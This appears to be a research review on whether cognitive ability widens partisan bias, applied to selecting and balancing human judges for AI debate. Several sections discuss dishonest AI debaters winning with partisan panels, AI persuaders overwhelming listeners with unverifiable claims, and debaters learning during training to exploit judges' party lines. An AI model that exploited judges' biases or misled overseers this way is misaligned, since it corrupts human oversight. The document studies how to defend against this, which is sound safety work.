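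The next table uses the published regressions to give the gap in risk ratings between people one standard deviation above and one standard deviation below the average on each scale of values or politics. It gives this gap at low and high ability, which are one standard deviation below and above average. The gaps are in standard deviations of the risk rating.

| Risk | How the researchers defined the sides | Gap at low ability | Gap at high ability |
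|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Worldview | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| Nuclear power | Worldview | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Both risks combined | Party and ideology | 0.58 | 1.10 |

On the 0 to 10 scale, the climate gap was 4.7 points at low ability and 5.6 at high ability, so most of the gap was already present among the less able. Allowing the gap to vary with ability raised the share of variation that the model explained from 30% to 31%. In the last row, the gap nearly doubles with ability, so the size of the widening depends heavily on how researchers define the sides.

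People on both sides worried less about nuclear power the more able they were, but worry fell more steeply with ability among hierarchical individualists. The gap between two groups can therefore widen even when both move in the same direction.

Kahan and colleagues suggested that able people are better at identity-protective cognition. They called this interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental tests. Three of them ran the gun-control experiment the following year.

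### Education and six contested subjects

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed answers to the General Social Survey, a large national survey, from 2006 and 2010. They examined six topics and measured education in three ways: the person's highest qualification, whether they had taken science courses at both school and college, and their score on a science test marked from 0 to 11.

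The next table shows roughly how the gap between a "liberal" and a "conservative" varied with test score on four of the subjects. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between their chances of accepting the scientific view, for beliefs that about half of people hold. The calculation assumes that the average relationship between politics and belief holds for someone with an average score.

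| Subject | Gap two points below the average score | Gap two points above | Did the gap widen significantly with the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | 20 | 34 | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 14 | 23 | No, though it did with the other two measures of education |
| Genetically modified food | 9 | 8 | No |
| Nanotechnology | 5 | −10 (conservatives more accepting) | No |

The gap on government funding of stem cell research more than doubled between the same two scores. The gap on climate change grew about tenfold, but that analysis included only 141 people, so the figure isn't reliable.

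Genetically modified food and nanotechnology were controversial, but the parties had not taken opposing sides on them. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be more likely to know when their political or religious community has chosen a side, and therefore what they are supposed to think or say. They also mention that educated people may be better at defending their beliefs and more confident. The data can't separate these explanations, and Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon University, "We can only speculate about the underlying causes."

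Two findings suggest that skill is not the whole explanation. Earlier surveys had found the same widening among people who merely thought they knew a lot, which confidence explains better than skill does. The political gap on climate change was also no wider among people who knew more about the polar regions, although facts about the subject should help anyone defend a position on it. This second finding is weak evidence because it comes from the same 141 people.

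### Verbal ability in the pandemic

In *Ability-related political polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Shoots-Reinhard, Goodwin and colleagues (2021) followed the dispute over the virus from near its beginning, surveying 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020. Liberals reported more distress and saw the virus as a greater threat, while conservatives were less willing to buy products from Wuhan. These differences were larger among people with greater verbal ability.

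But partisan gaps over the coronavirus weren't larger among people with greater numeric ability, according to *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* (Dolan, 2021). Ellen Peters, who co-wrote both the 2012 survey and the gun-control experiment, was also one of the researchers on the pandemic study. The 2012 survey had combined numeracy with science knowledge, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. The pandemic study measured numeracy by itself, and its result is a problem for any theory in which skill with numbers drives people apart.

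The verbal result also appeared in a second survey of 4,494 people, on the risks of COVID-19, "Medicare for All" and a ban on some semi-automatic rifles. One probable reason is that liberals with greater verbal ability were more likely to get COVID-19 news from outlets such as the *New York Times*, and conservatives with greater verbal ability from outlets such as Fox News. The two groups were then learning different things about the virus, regardless of how they reasoned about the information.

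*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence that the partisan divide in the United States was wider among better reasoners in December 2020, but not in March. This could mean that better reasoners needed time to learn where each party stood, although Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues saw a similar pattern within months of the pandemic's start.

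### Seventeen subjects instead of a few

Researchers tend to study the subjects on which the parties are famously divided. If ability widens the partisan gap only on those, generalizing from them gives a distorted picture of how politics affects beliefs about science. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres therefore asked about 17 subjects that a separate group of Americans considered politically divisive. They surveyed two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, and measured "cognitive sophistication" with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and a test of whether people find meaningless sentences profound.

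The table shows how strongly sophistication correlated with the answer that the researchers coded as pro-science, for six of the 17 subjects.

| Subject | Democrats, sample 1 | Republicans, sample 1 | Democrats, sample 2 | Republicans, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Human evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Sexism and the gender pay gap | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
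| Safety of nuclear power | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On vaccines and genetically modified food, more sophisticated people were closer to the scientific view, by a similar amount in both parties. Across all the subjects, parties and samples, sophistication correlated with more pro-science beliefs in 40 of 68 cases and with less pro-science beliefs in six. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that thinking rarely makes people's beliefs less pro-science.

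They also tested whether sophistication moved Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, a pattern they think identity-protective cognition requires. It did so in only three of 34 tests (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang), all in the second sample.

That test is too strict. A gap widens whenever ability helps one side more than the other, even if it never pushes anyone away from the science. In the first sample, more sophisticated Democrats were more convinced of global warming, while Republicans were equally doubtful at every level of sophistication, so the gap grew. The strong form of the motivated numeracy effect likewise predicts that ability makes no difference to how well people read tables with uncongenial results. Pennycook and colleagues reply that a correlation of zero can have many causes. They are right, so the lack of a trend among Republicans doesn't settle the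 matter in either direction.

If we look only for a widening gap, the correlations suggest one in both samples on five of the 17 subjects: global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, the pay gap and whether sex is binary. These are also the five subjects on which ideology predicted beliefs best in the first sample. The gap therefore widens fairly reliably on subjects that already divide the parties clearly, and inconsistently or not at all on the others.

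*Understanding factual belief polarization* linked more education to a wider gap in factual beliefs about climate change, but found only weak evidence of this for redistribution and no such pattern for immigration. Among the science questions that *A four-level model of political polarization over science* examined in ten European countries, climate change was the most politically divisive. Much of this research is about climate change, which may be a poor guide to other issues.

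Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments on climate change to see whether political motives caused the wider gap among sophisticated people. Participants rated their agreement with arguments on both sides from 0 to 100, and some were told to view the information "through a political lens". In the second experiment, which had 911 participants, the estimated gap in agreement between congenial and uncongenial arguments without this instruction was 6 points for people who solved none of the puzzles and 38 for people who solved them all. With the instruction, the gaps were 16 and 21 points. The first experiment showed a similar but less clear pattern (p = 0.08).

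If political motivation were what drove sophisticated people apart, a stronger political motive should have widened the gap between them, but the gap narrowed. The researchers concede that the instruction may have made some people notice their bias and suppress it, so this isn't a clean test of the theory. The result does show that a wide gap among able people doesn't have to grow when politics becomes more prominent.

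### True and false headlines

The evidence that most favours a link between ability and partisan judgement comes from research on misinformation. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news was true or false, making 256,337 judgements in all. It included several times as many people as any study of the covariance task.

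Sultan and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how well someone tells true news from false, separately from response bias, which is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". A simple accuracy score mixes the two. Analytical thinkers were better at discrimination but also showed a stronger partisan bias, according to the summary that the science news service idw published. They were more inclined than other people to call news true when it suited their politics, which Sultan and colleagues call motivated reflection.

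Analytical readers can be more accurate than other readers and also more influenced by whether a headline is congenial. In an invented example, an analytical reader answers "true" to 85% of true headlines and 35% of false ones when they are congenial, and to 65% of true headlines and 15% of false ones when they are uncongenial. A less analytical reader answers "true" to 65% of true headlines and 45% of false ones when they are congenial, and to 55% and 35% when they are uncongenial. The analytical reader is right 75% of the time and the other reader 60%, but congeniality raises the analytical reader's "true" answers by 20 points and the other reader's by only 10.

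The finding shouldn't be dismissed, since the sample is very large and people made the judgement on the spot. But a headline contains almost no evidence, so readers have to judge whether the story is plausible from what they already know, and people who follow politics on different sides know different things. A numerate person, by contrast, can read a table about handgun bans without any background knowledge. The headline result could therefore come from analytical thinkers making more use of their prior beliefs.

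### Reasoning alike from different information

Ana and Ben follow the news about a disputed claim that both initially think is 50% likely to be true. Each doubles the odds after a report in favour and halves them after a report against. Ana's newspaper prints three reports in favour for every one against, and Ben's prints one in favour for every three against.

| Reports that each has read | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence | Gap |
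|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 8 | 94% | 6% | 88 points |

They use the same rule, and neither favours a side, but the gap between them grows with every report they read. A survey comparing people who read a lot with people who read little would show the same widening as the surveys on climate change.

If Ana and Ben both read one more report in favour, Ana rises from 94% to 97% and Ben from 6% to 11%. If they both see a table of counts and can do the division, they will give the same answer about what it shows, however far apart they are on the claim itself. So surveys can show a wide gap among knowledgeable people even when the congeniality gap in the covariance task does not grow with numeracy, because survey answers reflect years of reading and the task tests the reading of one table.

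Ana and Ben aren't ideal reasoners, because neither allows for the slant of their newspaper. They may also have chosen their newspapers because they wanted agreeable news, like the students who mostly opened arguments from like-minded sources. The widening can therefore come from motivated choices about what to read, but a survey of beliefs can't distinguish those choices from growing up in a household that took a particular newspaper.

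An experiment that gives everyone the same information is a better test. Pennycook and colleagues cite one by van der Linden and others, in which educated partisans began further apart on climate change than less educated ones. After learning how much scientists agree, both sides moved towards accepting climate change, whatever their education.

Knowing the party line can have the same effect as reading different news, even if nobody studies the evidence. Suppose that half of less informed people and 90% of well-informed people know their party's position on some new technology, and that everyone who knows it adopts it while the rest choose at random. The parties will be 50 points apart among the less informed and 90 points apart among the well informed. Adopting the party's view may be a poor way to form a belief, but people who know that view are equally likely to adopt it in both groups.

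More consistent answers also widen a measured gap. If two groups truly differ by 5 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but 40% of the less able people in each group answer at random and only 10% of the more able do, a survey will show a gap of 3 points among the less able and 4.5 among the more able. Careless answering is common in online surveys, and 453 of the 1,018 people in Pennycook and colleagues' second sample failed at least one attention check. In that sample the main correlations were very similar for people who passed and people who failed, so carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the pattern there.

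Many ordinary processes widen the gap, so finding a wider one is only weak evidence for the motivated numeracy effect. Suppose we'd expect a wider gap on climate change with 90% probability if the effect is real, and with 80% probability if it isn't, because of differences in news, party cues and consistency. Someone who gave the effect a 50% chance of being real before seeing the wider gap should then give it 53%.

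## What do the findings imply for choosing judges of AI debates?

Surveys and table-reading tasks can reveal people's biases, but experiments with debates are needed to find out how far those biases affect verdicts. A few researchers have run such experiments with judges who held opposing beliefs beforehand. None of the debate experiments described below reports a test of the judges' numeracy or political knowledge, so we have no estimate, for judges of debates, of d, the growth in the congeniality gap with ability. Advice on choosing judges therefore has to combine these experiments with the evidence from tables.

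### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles, so the researchers knew the answers.

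In the debates, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes, and judges gave a verdict before and after it.

| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
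|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate. The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are how much higher final accuracy was with debate than with the single adviser. They differ mainly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

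The two groups were almost equally accurate both before and after the debates, so their similar accuracy afterwards doesn't show that debate cancels the effect of prior belief. Many of the claims probably suited neither side, such as the one that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. The published results can't show a congeniality gap, because they compare groups of judges across all the claims. If sceptics and mainstream judges each did well on claims that suited them and badly on the others, the two groups would have similar averages even if the gap was large. The comparison between groups is also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from mainstream judges being 8 points less accurate than sceptics to their being 10 points more accurate.

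The design also favours debate over the single adviser. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore already had practice at the task. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than in the earlier sessions, so they probably didn't know much more, but they may have been better at following an argument.

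In the single-adviser sessions, judges gave up their beliefs easily. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one, and mainstream judges did so about 60% of the time. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right. People who defended their prior beliefs skilfully would have switched less, but most of these beliefs concerned narrow facts that the judges had probably never argued about.

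Rahman and colleagues recorded the judges' education, political stance and experience with AI. Their statistical model of the single-adviser sessions includes political stance. Their model of the debates instead includes whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside, partly because an automatic procedure selected that variable. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how a judge's politics affected verdicts in debates.

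### Unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on ten subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). About half of the judges started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than GPT-4o.

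Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), but barely changed with a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the 57.6% a margin of about ±10 points. So although the improvement was statistically significant, the judges' final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing.

Political parties don't take positions on these topics, and people had little reason to protect their beliefs about them. The experiment suggests that debate can correct an ordinary misconception. The COVID-19 experiment only partly shows whether debate can also correct a belief that a judge's friends and party share.

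### Language models that play partisans

Experimenters could study partisan judging much more cheaply if language models could stand in for partisans. Rahman and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o personas matching each human judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In debates, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges (70.1%).

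That makes persona judges look useful as judges, but it counts against them as stand-ins for the people they imitate. A model that reasoned like a particular person should have been about as accurate as that person. In debates, the model and the person reached the same verdict on a claim 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 61% of the time. The persona judges therefore matched their human counterparts only a little more often than expected by chance.

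Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten language models. The original experimenters had pushed some of their 8,558 participants towards their party's view, for example by warning them that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and encouraged others to be accurate. The models' opinions didn't shift between conditions as people's had. No model's pattern of answers correlated strongly with the human pattern, and several models declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers left them out of parts of the analysis. The researchers gave most of the models no persona. They added demographic details for some models in one experiment, and their conclusion stayed the same.

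Pate and colleagues contrast this with work by Dash and others in 2025, in which giving a model traits such as political affiliation biased its behaviour in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Both results can be true, because a model without instructions may have no side to defend, while a model told to be a Republican may produce what it has learned to expect of Republicans. We therefore can't learn much about d in people from a persona study. Kahan and colleagues' experiment is famous, and a model trained on many accounts of it could reproduce the published pattern whether or not real partisans behave that way.

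Designers who use models as judges still have to test them for bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight model judges and finds that the more accurate ones were much less affected by the order of the two answers. But one of the stronger models, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order. This result is only an analogy for political bias, but here ability reduced a bias without removing it.

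### Political knowledge and AI persuasion

Experiments on AI persuasion are much larger than those on debate, and they involve political subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers recorded people's political knowledge mainly so that models could tailor their arguments to each person. This tailoring, which in some conditions also used details such as age and party, added only 0.4 points to the average change of opinion. The main results don't compare the effect on more and less knowledgeable people, so we can't tell from them whether political knowledge protects against persuasion or makes people more stubborn.

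*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations and found that AI changed people's opinions more. Of the 14 listener characteristics tested, only initial attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly affected the size of this advantage. AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more.

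This is knowledge of one issue, not of politics in general, and the figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders rather than how far people moved. The difference could mean that knowledgeable people resist persuasion better, or that they had already heard many of the facts, which would leave an AI with less to add. Either way, the 1.6-point difference is small, and AI was clearly ahead in both groups.

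Another of their findings matters more for the design of debates. AI persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, about 37 per conversation, and listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers made AI write messages as short and slow as a human's, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached.

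Unlike these listeners, a debate judge hears an opponent who can challenge false claims. But an opponent can't answer 37 claims in a short reply, so it makes sense to limit the length of each turn. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words. The experiments described here don't test whether such a limit makes partisan judges fairer.

### How a debate differs from reading a table

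In the covariance task, a person works alone on a problem with a hidden trap, gets no feedback and usually gains nothing from being right. A debate can change all of these conditions, and researchers have tested most of the changes one at a time, mainly outside debates.

| What a debate can add | Closest test on political data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else does the arithmetic | Gustafsson and colleagues printed the percentages | The gap shrank, though practice may explain part of this |
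| An opponent points out errors | Ballarini and Sloman showed competing readings | The gap almost vanished among numerate students, in a very small sample |
| Payment for correct verdicts | Khanna and Sood paid for accurate answers | The gap shrank, but people still judged the credibility of the data by their politics |
| Training | McKenna and Dunning taught statistics | The gap did not shrink |

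The arithmetic matters for d as well as for the gap. Suppose two debaters argue about the original gun table. One says that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and in only 107 without one. The other replies that this is 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of the rest. The judge then only has to understand why the proportions are the right comparison. If most judges can do that, numeracy predicts accuracy less well, and numerate partisans have less of an advantage to use selectively. On this reasoning, d should be smaller in a debate than in the covariance task, where the best estimate of d is already close to zero.

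In other ways, a debate is harder to judge fairly than a table. Someone reading a table only has to say what it shows, but a judge has to say what is true, and a sensible judge will give some weight to prior belief. Debaters also choose their arguments to win, and may find weaknesses in a judge that an invented table didn't expose. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues directly tested the effect of having an opposing debater, but neither team trained its debaters against the judges or compared verdicts on answers that suited a judge's party with verdicts on answers that didn't.

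### Ten judges and one vote

We can use the accuracy formula to work out how much d would matter for a panel. Suppose a judge of average ability is right 60% of the time (a = 0.60), each standard deviation of ability adds 6 percentage points (b = 0.06), and the congeniality gap for an average judge is 9 points (c = 0.09). These inputs are illustrative. The values of b and c are close to what Stagnaro and colleagues found for tables, but the real values for debates are unknown.

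For judges one standard deviation above average, z = 1 and the formula gives

congenial answer: 0.66 + (0.09 + d)/2

uncongenial answer: 0.66 − (0.09 + d)/2

If d = 0, these judges are right 70.5% of the time when the true answer suits their side and 61.5% of the time when it doesn't. If d = 0.12, the figures are 76.5% and 55.5%. The second case is the strong form of the motivated numeracy effect, because d is twice b. This value of d is about three times the largest value consistent with Stagnaro and colleagues' data.

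If half of the judges come from each party, the average judge is right 66% of the time in both cases. More generally, if the true answer is congenial to a share s of the judges, their average accuracy is

0.66 + (s − 0.5)(0.09 + d)

If seven judges in ten belong to the party that the true answer suits, the panel averages 67.8% when d = 0 and 70.2% when d = 0.12. If the true answer suits the other party, the same panel averages 64.2% and 61.8%, respectively.

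Panels usually decide by majority, which changes these figures. The next table gives the chance that a panel of ten reaches the right verdict, assuming the judges' errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties.

| Judges | All from one party, answer congenial | All from one party, answer uncongenial | Five from each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 82% | 63% | 73% |
| Abler, d = 0 | 91% | 76% | 85% |
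| Abler, d = 0.12 | 96% | 63% | 85% |

Voting makes panels more accurate but also widens the gap. Among the abler judges, a 9-point gap between individual verdicts becomes 14 points for a one-party panel, and a 21-point gap becomes 33. This matters for training because a debater defending a falsehood congenial to the panel would win 24% of the time if d = 0 and 37% if d = 0.12. A balanced panel avoids the problem in this model, and abler judges improve it by the same amount whatever the value of d.

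The assumption of independent errors is too generous. Some debates will mislead most judges, perhaps because the dishonest debater found a good argument or the honest one missed the point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a standard way to model this for panels of language models, and it works equally well for people. Instead of giving every question the same chance p of a correct verdict, it draws a separate chance q for each question from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

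q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

This s is separate from the share of judges above. The average of q is p, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. On questions where q is below one half, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

If each judge is right 66% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of nine judges gives the right verdict 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, this falls to 73%, and adding more judges would not raise it above about 76%. Reducing shared errors would therefore help more than enlarging the panel.

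Balancing a panel by party cancels the errors that each party makes in its own favour, but not the errors that both parties make. A balanced panel would still share a tendency like the one in the original gun experiment, where people of average politics were much better at reading the table when it showed that the ban raised crime.

### Screening for ability

The evidence doesn't support rejecting able judges on the grounds that they might be more partisan. Abler judges would do worse than less able ones on uncongenial questions only if d were more than 2b, which is about 10 to 12 points. Stagnaro and colleagues' data rule out a d that large.

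The benefit of screening is modest, though. If scores follow a bell curve, the best 38% of candidates average about one standard deviation above the mean. Choosing only those candidates would add 5 or 6 points of accuracy on the table task. Debate itself added 7 points for Rahman and colleagues' judges and 16 for Carro and colleagues'. We also don't know whether a test of word problems predicts who judges debates well.

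A better screening test would have candidates judge debates with known answers. This would measure the skill the designer needs, including noticing when a debater has avoided a question. The true answer should suit the left in half of the debates and the right in the other half. With only a few debates per person, the test can identify poor judges but not biased ones. If a judge is right in 7 of 10 debates where the true answer suits their politics and 5 of 10 where it doesn't, the gap is 20 percentage points, but its margin of error is more than 40.

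Political knowledge is less useful for screening judges. The evidence on whether it increases bias is weak, and the people who know most about an issue may be the ones who can spot a false claim about it. It would be more direct to ask candidates how strongly they feel about the question being debated, and to keep those with the strongest views off the panel when others are available.

### Balancing by politics

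The congeniality gap has replicated much better than its growth with ability, so it is the better reason to balance a panel by party. Balancing works whatever the value of d, so designers don't have to settle the dispute about motivated numeracy first. They should balance after screening for ability, because screening may remove more people from one party than the other. If d is above zero, the judges who pass are also those whose party affects their judgments most.

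Designers have reason to balance a panel on judges' factual beliefs as well as their party, because people's politics and factual beliefs overlapped only slightly in Stagnaro and colleagues' data. A panel with five Democrats and five Republicans could still contain eight people who believe that gun bans cut crime. Asking judges for their opinion before the debate, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did, lets the designer balance the panel on belief too.

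How a panel combines its verdicts also matters. Of the panel methods that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges, weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. When panels without a diverse membership discussed the question, minorities that started with the right belief switched sides more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. In diverse panels, minorities that started with the wrong belief switched more often. That is a reason to collect each judge's vote before any discussion and to be wary of discussion among like-minded judges.

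None of Carro and colleagues' panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges, however many judges they used. This may be because copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, are likely to make the same mistakes. Pate and colleagues also note that most language models lean left, so adding more models to a panel doesn't necessarily make it politically balanced. If a designer trains a model to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, the people who supply those verdicts need to be politically balanced too.

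### Measuring the gap in one's own debates

Because the evidence comes from other tasks, a designer planning to use debate on political questions should measure c and d directly. The simplest way is to run debates on divisive questions with known answers, such as what official statistics show about crime or wages, and record each judge's party, ability and prior opinion. Comparing verdicts before and after the debate would show whether debate narrows the gap. Giving some judges a single adviser instead would show whether any narrowing is due to the opponent.

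A designer can estimate the congeniality gap even on questions where nobody knows the truth, by showing the same transcript to judges from both parties and subtracting one party's percentage for a given answer from the other's. Suppose the left favours one answer, and the judges are the abler ones, with d = 0.12. If that answer is true, 76.5% of left-wing judges and 55.5% of right-wing judges choose it. If it is false, 44.5% and 23.5% do. The difference is 21 points either way. Repeating the comparison at different levels of ability gives d. The difference can't show which party is right, and it will include any honest disagreement about the facts, so the judges' prior opinions are worth recording.

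The sample has to be large, but judges can each decide many debates. Suppose that n judges each give m verdicts, half on congenial answers and half on uncongenial ones. A verdict has a variance of about 1/4, so each judge's own gap has a sampling variance of about 1/m. If the judges' true gaps also vary with a standard deviation of τ for reasons unrelated to ability, then

SE(d) = √((1/m + τ²)/n)

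If τ is 15 points, 200 judges who each decide 20 debates would give a standard error of 1.9 points, small enough to detect a d of about 5 points with 80% power. At 11 minutes per debate, that is about 730 hours of judging, which would cost about $12,000 at the $16 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid for their screening survey. Their study had 51 judges who decided about nine debates each, so it could have detected only a d of about 14 points or more, even if it had included a numeracy test and suitable questions.

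A designer who can't recruit enough judges for this can still measure the gap itself, which takes far fewer. With the same τ, 50 judges who each decide 20 debates would be enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. The result would show whether party lines affect verdicts enough to justify balancing every panel. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the debaters are learning to exploit party lines.
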